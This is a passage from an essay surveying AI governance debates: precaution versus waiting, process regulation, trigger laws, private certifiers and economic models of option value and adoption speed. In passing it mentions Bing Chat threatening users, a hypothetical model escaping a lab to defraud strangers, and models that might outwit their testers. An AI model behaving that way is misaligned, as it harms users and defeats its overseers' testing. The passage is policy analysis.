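Hanson advised waiting because people will know more later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reply that the knowledge may be useless by then, because intervening can become less effective over time. They study systems whose parts affect one another, such as power grids, where a power cut can bring down the internet and so cause more power cuts. Their main analogy is an epidemic, in which closing a border works best before the virus has spread,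 when officials know least about it.

They argue that where harm spreads quickly and exponentially, the losses from delay often multiply, while the cost of early safeguards often grows linearly. They give no figures, but a hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose many banks use the same AI trading tool, which may contain a hidden fault. If it does, the fault costs $1 million in the first week and the weekly loss doubles after that, so the total after n weeks is (2ⁿ − 1) million dollars. Safeguards that would prevent the loss cost $5 million a week, or 5n million dollars over n weeks.

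| Weeks | Total loss if the fault exists | Expected loss if the chance of a fault is 1 in 100 | Total cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $15 million | $0.15 million | $20 million |
| 8 | $255 million | $2.6 million | $40 million |
| 12 | $4.1 billion | $41 million | $60 million |
| 16 | $65.5 billion | $655 million | $80 million |

The safeguards are justified from the fifth week if the fault certainly exists, and from the thirteenth if the chance that it exists is only 1 in 100. A hundredfold disagreement about the probability, like those among forecasters of AI risk, therefore shifts the date by only eight weeks. The argument is attractive mainly because it makes the decision depend less on a probability that no one can know.

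But this argument assumes that the doubling continues and that the cost of precaution grows linearly. If the banks would shut the tool down before total losses reached $1 billion, a 1-in-100 chance would mean an expected loss below $10 million, the cost of two weeks of safeguards. The cost of a guardrail on a trading tool probably does grow linearly, but the cost of a rule that slows medical research might not, since discoveries build on one another and the losses from delay compound as well.

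Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. They limit the argument to risks that spread fast through connected systems, and say that an AI working in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks. One measure they have in mind is tightening a safety standard when interim test results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report.

### Money, influence and the evidence

An unregulated technology also gains defenders, and this half of the Collingridge dilemma worries advocates of early rules most. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes this happening with AI, as companies and politicians say that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri thinks this strategy fails to achieve its goal because leads are so short. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.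 The belief survives, in Abiri's view, because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. The figures suggest that speed gives little lasting advantage, but also that one country's restraint would only briefly delay a dangerous capability.

Cochrane worried instead that rich companies would capture the regulator. The two worries are compatible, because an industry with enough money can block a rule or shape it in its own favor. Legislators probably have more freedom to write a rule before the industry becomes rich, but acting early doesn't protect the agency from capture later.

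Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the same interests affect what anyone knows about the risks. If so, a government that waits for evidence is relying on a skewed sample. They describe several sources of bias:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
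- Researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, and much harder to find the subtler prejudice that remains. When Ren and colleagues examined tests meant to measure harmlessness, many turned out mostly to track how capable a model was.
- A good record can precede a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth launch.
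- AI researchers are wealthier and less diverse than the people their work affects. They may overlook harms that follow, say, India's lines of caste and language.
- The field values performance. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that performance overwhelmingly outweighed user rights and ethical principles among the values they expressed.
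- Industry pays for much of the research. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a large technology company or taken its money, according to Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla.

If *Challenger* had a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight, it would still have had about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of surviving nine flights. A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even a long one may not be enough when the catastrophe is rare.

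Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, but some pressures would make it look more dangerous. Companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and researchers who are paid to look for dangers have some reason to find them.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented this tactic in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which covers the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each time, industry interests promoted doubtful science and said that it was too soon to act. Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations without labels and ask the reader to guess their sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is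 from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

That is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. It's much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because people would use the same words about a danger that was unproven and perhaps unreal. The comparison also draws on disputes in which the harm turned out to be real. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, which the industry was trying to obscure, but nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction from AI.

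The ozone layer is a better parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look for it. Casper and colleagues want AI law to give people a similar reason to look for harm from AI.

### Regulation that produces evidence

Their proposal depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For a process rule, they argue, ignorance is a reason to hurry, because the rule is how a government finds out. They set out 15 goals of this kind:

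- Developers would register their most capable systems, including those they never release, and document each system's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale.
- They would also have to document internal risk assessments, independent ones, plans to reduce risks to society, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power, and procedures for shutting a system down.
- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators the full ones. Courts could compare a defendant's paperwork with that of its competitors.
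- Governments would set up institutes to study and test AI, require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and make developers report serious incidents.

The documents matter because companies currently have a reason not to write them. Lawyers warn engineers that a jury may read their emails about design faults, so a company that looks hard for problems creates evidence against itself. A legal duty to investigate removes the advantage of staying ignorant. If courts can also compare companies, each has some reason to be at least as careful as its rivals. Voluntary disclosure is less effective because companies can publish only what makes them look good.

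Dickinson and Frazier's objection to compute thresholds is weaker when a threshold triggers registration instead of a ban. An error in setting the threshold for a ban may keep a useful product off the market, while the same error with registration makes some companies fill in a form unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues call that burden "practically negligible" and note that leading developers have already promised to do many of the more demanding things on the list.

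It is too strong to call the burden of process regulation negligible. American environmental impact statements are also process regulation, and agencies have often taken years to complete them. An independent assessment of every frontier model could become a similar bottleneck, especially if nobody may release a model until its assessment is finished. Casper and colleagues answer a related fear, that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, by saying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. That is a fair answer to companies that would rather the public didn't know, but the paperwork itself could still grow.

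### How far the evidence-based camp disagrees

Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. The article argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that, before governments adopt "highly committal" measures, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". It calls for a classification of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much AI adds to each existing danger, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. The research on added danger is more than a delaying tactic, because restricting a model achieves little if the model only repeats what a library already offers. The blueprint would also let governments prepare a response before they need it.

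Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. They also object that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that it didn't disclose. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong. Bengio and colleagues, who want strict rules, also include several people with company ties, which they disclosed.

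The camps overlap considerably. Dawn Song of Berkeley signed both Bommasani's article and the one by Bengio and colleagues. Casper thanks Bommasani for discussions, and both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Bommasani's article calls for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, which make up much of Casper's list, but it doesn't specify the role of regulators.

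The two groups differ mainly over whether to compel developers to produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues would require it by law now, while Bommasani and his co-authors ask policymakers to fund research on risk and look into transparency requirements. They disagree little about incident reports but much more about unprecedented catastrophes, because a high standard of evidence might not be met until one happens.

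### Does this justify banning anything?

Critics say that governments allowed to act without proof could ban anything that someone can imagine going wrong. This objection applies to the broadest versions of precaution, and most writers who favor early regulation add a limit. Druzin and colleagues rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, he wants regulators to choose the cheapest measures that work. Where research can't establish a probability, Wilson would require steps of modest cost against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Bengio and colleagues would exempt small, predictable models and focus on the few most powerful ones.

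Two cases from physics help show whether such limits would allow anything new. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. Hughes recounts that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, suggested that a chance of three in a million would be too high. The team satisfied itself before the test that ignition was impossible. Critics later feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Wilson complains that the collider's scientists assessed the risks of their own work, but they had a good answer to the critics' fear, because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

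In both cases a demand for proof of safety did not amount to a ban, because physicists could point to a theory or a natural record. AI developers have neither. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask them for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks stay within set limits, as aviation companies already provide. They believe that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They give no calculation, and the claim is much more plausible for preparation, such as training inspectors and collecting incident reports, than for a prohibition. A developer could probably make a convincing safety case for a weak model today, but perhaps nobody could for a model that might outwit its testers. Requiring a safety case would then ban such models until someone worked out how to make one.

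## The case for starting light and tightening later

Some writers want governments to begin early, with rules that everyone expects to change. They agree with the sceptics that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and with the other side that governments will be too late if they start from nothing after an accident. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends this approach as the default for emerging technologies "from climate to AI". Regulators would review their rules periodically and revise them as they learn.

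A promise to revise the rules means little unless someone has both the power and a reason to revise them. Supporters of starting light disagree mostly about who that should be.

### An early start in existing agencies

Gregory Mandel, a law professor at Temple University, argued in *Regulating Emerging Technologies* (2009) that governance should start earlier than it usually does and then evolve with the technology. His reason for starting early is mainly political. While a technology is young, companies have little invested in any one product and campaigners haven't yet committed to opposing it. Neither side can be sure who will gain or lose from a given rule, so it's easier for them to agree on one. Mandel thinks the early ignorance that Collingridge saw as an obstacle can also help people compromise.

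In Mandel's model, mostly existing agencies make and enforce the rules. They begin by collecting data, closing gaps between agencies' powers, and encouraging companies to do more than the law requires. They add stricter rules if the data show they are needed. But nothing forces them to do so. An agency has to notice that the evidence has changed and then decide to act, perhaps against an industry that has grown rich in the meantime. Other designs try to make tightening the rules easier or automatic.

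### From soft law to a treaty

Three law professors at Arizona State University, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, worked out an international version in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, first published in 2006. They expected accidents that nobody could foresee, and thought governments would not have time to build an institution after one happened.

In a draft from about the same time, *International Regulatory Regimes for Nanotechnology*, Abbott, Gopalan and colleagues suggest three stages. The first is informal arrangements, such as meetings of national regulators, codes of conduct and a panel of independent experts. In the second, governments sign a framework convention. In the third, which comes only in the long run, governments consider mandatory international rules.

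A framework convention is a binding treaty that imposes few duties at first. It states a goal, creates a body that can make decisions, and sets a quick procedure for adding stricter agreements, called protocols. Suppose countries begin by reporting which nanomaterials their factories make, and an expert panel later finds that one kind of fibre scars workers' lungs. Governments could then negotiate a protocol that limits exposure, and each country that joined would enforce the limit at home. A country that disagreed could stay out of the protocol and remain in the convention.

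Starting light means making the first treaty weak on purpose. For example, some governments doubted that the ozone layer was in danger but accepted the Vienna Convention of 1985 because it committed them to nothing specific. Two years later, states agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals.

The same design has worked much more slowly for climate change. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol's binding cuts covered only industrialised countries, for the years 2008 to 2012. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, wrote in his 2008 *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* that "we have lost a crucial decade and a half."

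One explanation for the difference, from Abbott and colleagues, is that the Montreal Protocol became feasible only after DuPont, the main manufacturer of the chemicals, had found substitutes it could sell and agreed to stop production. A framework convention doesn't make countries willing to sign a later agreement, though it does make that agreement quicker to write.

Abbott and colleagues expected nanotechnology to be easier to regulate than climate change, because governments would not have to dismantle an old industry or assign blame for past damage. Governments began meeting in 2004 and tried to draft a fairly simple code of conduct. But four years of discussion produced no binding code or agreement, according to David Rejeski in *Comment One on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*.

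Blackwelder wanted an immediate moratorium instead. His best argument was that researchers could not trace an illness to its cause. By 2008, nanoparticles were in more than 600 consumer products, and without labels researchers could not tell who had been exposed, so they had no comparison group. A plan to tighten rules as evidence comes in will fail if nobody can collect the evidence. Compulsory labels would solve much of this problem without a ban, and a framework convention could include them as a light early rule.

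### Laws that wait for an event

Mandel's plan needs an agency to act again later, and the treaty plan needs a group of governments to do so. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009) themselves warned that legislatures and regulators were slowing down as technology was speeding up, and that the US Congress was unlikely to act promptly except on the most urgent or symbolic issues.

A slow legislature can vote on rules before they are needed. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany of Penn State proposes that politicians pass laws now whose duties take effect only if stated events occur. A trigger switches a rule on at a fixed point, a sliding scale tightens it by degrees, and a decision tree sets out different rules for different futures. For example, one branch of a law might provide extra unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs, while another might improve sick leave if AI created jobs. The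 state enforces an activated rule like any other law, and companies know in advance what they will have to do.

Several leading AI companies already have voluntary policies of this kind, called if-then commitments. A company might promise to add safeguards if its model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Skladany considers such promises insufficient because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough.

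A law triggered by rising unemployment takes effect after the damage has begun, which may be acceptable when benefits can replace lost wages. If the harm is irreversible, the law needs an earlier trigger, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Skladany doesn't settle who would certify that a trigger has been met, and this is a serious gap. A model's score can depend heavily on the testing software, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so whoever chose the software might decide whether the law applied. A company might also keep its model's score just below the threshold. The legislature would at least have to name a testing body and provide for appeals.

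Skladany says that legislators could always amend a law that no longer fitted the technology. In principle they could, but amending it would rely on the same slow legislature that the design was supposed to bypass.

### Private certifiers under public supervision

Dean Ball opposes most early AI laws, but in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he proposes that a legislature create a commission to license several competing private certifiers. Each certifier would need technical expertise and independence from the industry. AI companies could choose whether to join. The certifier would hold each company that joined to published safety standards and audit it once a year.

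In return, nobody could sue the company for damage done by people who misused its models. The company would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm that the company itself caused, for example if a model escaped from the company's laboratory and defrauded strangers.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a swindler cheats people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. The comparison works reasonably well for everyday misuse, but AI, unlike a telephone, can also give the swindler instructions for the fraud.

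Companies might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose its protection. A careful company would have good reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt, because if one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would leave companies that had done nothing wrong without protection, and the commission might hesitate to do it.

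Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, rely even more on private bodies. They would leave most of the detail to voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together. Developers would adopt whichever standards worked best and drop them when better ones appeared. The government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard, deal with market failures, and stop powerful companies from rigging the process.

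Mueller and Yoo admit that nobody has to follow such standards and that industry can capture the bodies that write them. They call their proposal second-best and object to critics who compare it with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist. As an example of real regulation, they cite the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme that would have given the police access to encrypted messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found major security flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

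The chip is a good example of officials choosing a bad technical standard. But people could reject it because their own messages were at risk, whereas the victim of someone else's AI model has no such choice. Mueller and Yoo's example of successful competition is Wi-Fi beating Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to a local network. This example also involves a compatibility standard, which companies have commercial reasons to adopt.

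Abbott and colleagues doubted that purely private bodies could govern an important technology. They pointed to ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet addresses, whose board concluded in 2002 that "a purely private organization will not work". Ball's commission is meant to supply the public authority that private bodies lack, but he would not give it broad power to write rules.

### When a model crosses the line

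Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Suppose also that both a trigger law and a private certifier's standards treat this ability as a danger threshold.

Under the trigger law, the company reports the result to a testing body that the legislature has named. If the body confirms it, duties that legislators wrote years earlier take effect. They might forbid public release until outside testers have tried and failed to get the instructions out of the model. The duties apply to every developer with such a model, including those that never promised anything. A company that releases its model anyway breaks the law. If the test turns out to be poor, it stays in force until the legislature changes it.

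Under Ball's plan, the certifier tells the company to add safeguards. The company can do so, or release the model as it is and risk losing its protection from lawsuits, but the certifier can't order it to stop. A competitor that never joined has no new duty, although its victims could still sue. But if the test is poor, the certifier could replace it in weeks, and another certifier may already be using a better one.

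Anton Leicht thinks the main flaw is the inability to stop a company. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a 2025 essay in The Dispatch on a California bill based on the same idea, he argues that private governance takes effect mostly after deployment. Developers who believe their next model will transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit. He compares the certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that rated risky loans highly before the 2008 financial crash and faced proper scrutiny only afterwards.

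Ball calls his scheme preemptive because certifiers would check companies before anyone was hurt. That is a fair argument for companies that want to keep their certificates, but not for one that would rather release a model than stay certified. The trigger law is therefore the better design for harms too large for any court to repair. Ball's plan is better where the danger is smaller and testers are still learning how to measure it.

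Leicht also notes that the scheme depends on liability law staying unpredictable, because companies will join only if they fear lawsuits. A legislature that made the law clearer and fairer would weaken their reason to get certified.

### Do provisional rules stay provisional?

Sceptics of regulation doubt that anyone will loosen a rule once it exists. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, wrote of the "near-permanence of regulation" and accepted soft law as the second-best option. Abbott and colleagues concede that regulations often reflect poor compromises and can be hard to amend.

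Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, but they can renew it without much thought. It is better to start with duties, such as reporting, that would be tolerable even if they became permanent. Regulators could also limit how fast a technology spreads and relax the limit as they learn, an approach economists have modelled.

Trigger laws cost companies little if the triggering event never happens, which addresses much of the sceptics' complaint. They have a different problem, though, because hardly anyone has a reason to update them while they are dormant. A law could come into force ten years later with a test designed for models that no longer exist, so someone would have to check the trigger regularly.

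### Who chooses the test?

Advocates of early rules have the opposite worry, that soft law lets companies set their own tests. Even an honest company will tend to prefer a test that its products can pass. The concern applies both to the voluntary nanotechnology schemes that several governments favoured in the 2000s and to AI companies' if-then commitments.

One reply is that soft law is only the first stage. Vincent Johnson, also writing about nanotechnology, argued that voluntary codes create expectations which governments can later turn into binding law. That can happen, but the talks Rejeski described show that even the voluntary stage may produce very little. Another reply is to limit the industry's influence over whoever sets the test. Mueller and Yoo want open participation and government support for standards bodies. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies,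 capping the number who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the board.

These safeguards deal with conflicts of interest better than with ignorance. Ball's commission would have to recognise a weak test, but one of his reasons for using private certifiers is that governments lack such expertise. But it would be easier for the commission to catch an auditor who ignored violations than to write the standard itself. Leicht would accept private governance only if governments built up their own expertise at the same time.

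Even a well-run system for revising rules has trouble with the largest risks, because regulators can't learn from a mistake that nobody survives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* therefore treats extreme risks separately, recommending that regulators first specify the outcomes and then use scenarios to imagine how they might happen. Such exercises could help a legislature choose a trigger for tighter rules, but they can't show that the rules would tighten in time.

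## Does waiting pay? What economic models say

Sceptics of early regulation expect people to know more later, while its advocates fear mistakes that nobody can undo. Economists have studied these two ideas together since the 1970s, at first for decisions such as whether to dam a river, and now for AI. Their models can't settle when a government should regulate, and are useful mainly for showing which facts the answer depends on and how one modest-looking assumption can reverse it.

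### Option value

Suppose a landowner could clear a wood to make a slightly more valuable farm, but a survey next year may find a rare species there. She can still clear the wood later, but she can't restore it once it's gone. The farm would have to be worth much more than the wood to justify clearing it now, so she should wait. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies that adopt AI. A company that can't recover its investment and doesn't know what it will earn should generally commit only if it expects more than a small profit.

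Restrictions can also be hard to undo, so this is not simply an argument for restricting new technology. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers and acid rain turns out to be fairly harmless, the money can't be recovered, which is a reason to delay the policy. But acid rain might also ruin a lake permanently, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects. Their size depends on how uncertain people are now and how quickly they will learn more.

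### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. It yields 10 per period if benign and loses 60 per period if harmful. There are two periods, and society can deploy the technology now or wait one period. If society deploys it now, everyone learns by the end of the first period whether it is harmful.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
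| Deploy now; society can withdraw a harmful technology | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 12 |
| Deploy now; society can't withdraw it | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hold back; the truth comes out meanwhile | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Hold back; nobody learns anything | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold back; the truth comes out, but there is a one-in-three chance that the government never lifts the restriction | 0 | ⅔ × 9 = 6 | 6 |

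If society can withdraw the technology, deploying it now is best (12 against 9). If withdrawal is impossible, holding back is better when laboratory tests will reveal the truth about the technology (9 against 6), but deploying is better when only use will reveal it (6 against 3). If there is a one-in-three chance that a restriction will never end, holding back is worth no more than deploying a technology that nobody can recall, and if the chance is higher, it is worth less.

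The two most important questions are therefore whether learning about a technology requires deploying it, and whether the technology or the rule is harder to undo. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-source model that thousands of people have downloaded. Judging whether governments lift rules they no longer need requires historical evidence.

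If society will learn whether a technology is harmful with or without deploying it, deploying now is best when the probability of harm is below about 8 percent, even if the technology cannot be withdrawn. Above about 14 percent, holding back is best even if it can be withdrawn. Between those thresholds, deploying now is best only if the technology can be withdrawn.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains two ways economists measure option value. Quasi-option value, from environmental economics, is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 9 − 3 = 6. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, from the study of business investment, is the gain from being able to postpone a decision. For the irreversible technology it is 9 − 6 = 3. Using the larger figure as the benefit of a delay ignores what society gives up while it waits.

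### When people learn by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, it happens at a random time.

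When a disaster occurs in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors that use the new technology suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. They give the example of schools that can't get rid of chatbots even after it is clear that the chatbots harm learning. The damage grows with the quality of the technology, because a more capable system can do more harm when people misuse it.

A planner who wanted the best result for society would let a sector switch when

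αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck:

- μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
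- The first term in the brackets is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on.
- The second is the damage, δ, beyond what the new technology still produces.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and gₙ and gₒ are the rates at which the two technologies improve.

The chance of a disaster, μ, falls with each quiet year, because a real danger would probably have appeared by then. Acemoglu and Lensman summarise this as "no news is good news". Sectors should therefore switch in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. The switch should usually start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

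A numerical example in an earlier draft, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), assumes that the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. Putting these figures into the condition gives the following results.

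| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. The faster-growing one takes longer for two reasons. First, faster improvement also makes the damage grow faster. At these rates, a loss of $1 a year that grows by 2.6 percent is worth about $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8 percent is worth $500. Second, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of them. The result holds only if the damage is large compared with the benefits. The faster-growing technology can also still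 be ahead in the early years, as it is after 20 years in the table.

These dates are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in using their conclusions. They chose 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. A more robust result is that companies will switch too early if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a regulator would need to know the likely damage in every sector. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors requires less knowledge, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that some ban of this kind would be better than no regulation.

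The slow pace also depends on the model's assumption that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn in practice.

### When people learn by use

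*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which people learn about a technology's harms only from its use. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so if 30 percent uses it, a real harm has a 30 percent chance of being discovered.

This favours faster adoption if society can withdraw the technology, sometimes even when deployment is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose the chance of harm in the two-period example were 20 percent instead of 10. Deploying for one period would lose 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60). But it would reveal whether the technology was harmful, and keeping it only if it was benign would gain 8 on average in the second period. The expected total is 4, compared with zero for never deploying. Deploying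 for the first period remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 25 percent.

If society can't withdraw the technology, learning by use has a more mixed effect. A planner who would otherwise deploy it everywhere should start with only some sectors, because those that adopt it can't give it up if it proves harmful. A planner who would otherwise reject it should sometimes allow limited use to learn more. In the original example, with a 10 percent chance of harm, the best choice under Gans's assumption is to deploy to three-quarters of the economy at first. That is worth about 6.4, compared with 6 for deploying everywhere and 3 for waiting.

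*Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a small trial as a third choice for a company, which pays a limited cost to learn how the technology works in its own offices and can still decide against it. For society, the value of a small trial depends on how much it can reveal. If a trial in a tenth of the economy always exposed a harmful technology, it would be worth 8.7 in the example, almost as much as learning without using the technology at all. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, it would be worth about 3.8, and society would do better to deploy everywhere.

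Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore about facts, and who is right probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for medicines and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could test whether an AI model helps people make a weapon, but could learn much less about how the model will affect students' motivation over several years.

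In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans compares ways to regulate a technology that people learn about mainly by using it. Making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, because they take possible harm into account and can respond to what they learn. This supports Robin Hanson's preference for liability, at least for moderate harms. But in Gans's main case the harm is at most twice the value of one step of technical progress, so we can infer little from the model about a catastrophe that would bankrupt whoever caused it.

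### Why a speed limit might work

In practice people learn both ways, since some side effects appear only when many people use a technology and others only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both. In its model, a company scales up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear much of the harm or because it would keep an unusually large share of the gains.

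The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy that leaves society best off in the worst case, where the company's knowledge is of the least helpful kind. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may spread by each date, achieves this. The regulator adjusts later caps as evidence comes in, and the company can expand up to the cap without paying a tax.

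To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and knew only what she knows now. If she would put an AI system for reading X-rays in 100 hospitals this year, the cap is 100 hospitals. No policy can guarantee a better result than she could get by controlling the technology herself, because the company may know nothing that she doesn't.

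The cap also never does worse than that on average. If the company has no bad news, it expands to 100 hospitals, as she would have done. If it stops at 60, it may have private data showing that the system misses tumours, or it may want more evidence before going further. The company worries less about harm than society does, so a risk big enough to stop the company would also be big enough to stop society. The cap therefore prevents the company from going too fast but still lets it use what it knows to go slower. A tax on each extra hospital could undermine this benefit, because the company might stop to save money even though the system was working well.

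Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. This partly answers the complaint that provisional rules become permanent, since a regulator who cares about society's welfare has no reason to keep the cap too low. A regulator might still do so for other reasons, such as fear of blame.

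The proof doesn't establish where the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. A sensible limit could be loose enough to have no effect for years. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

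### When the regulator makes mistakes

The planners in these models interpret evidence correctly and want what is best for everyone. Many sceptics doubt that this is true of regulators, so it is a serious gap that Gans mentions regulatory capture only in passing.

The two-period example shows roughly how much the regulator's accuracy matters. Holding back is worth 9 if she always makes the right decision once the evidence is in. Suppose instead that she errs one time in five, whether the technology is benign or harmful. She then approves a benign technology with probability 0.72 and a harmful one with probability 0.02, so holding back is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 6, no better than deploying an irreversible technology immediately. If the industry has captured her and she approves everything, holding back is worth 3, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

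But a bad regulator also makes early deployment less attractive. Deploying now is worth 12 if someone recognises the harm and withdraws the technology, but only 6 if nobody does. Sceptics who prefer to deal with problems as they appear still need a court or an agency that can do so. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that expertise matters because the best limit changes with what the regulator learns.

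### Harms that give no warning

It is reasonable to take a lack of harm so far as a sign that a technology is safe if a dangerous one would probably have done some damage by now. This is much less reasonable if AI becomes dangerous only at a level of ability that no system has yet reached.

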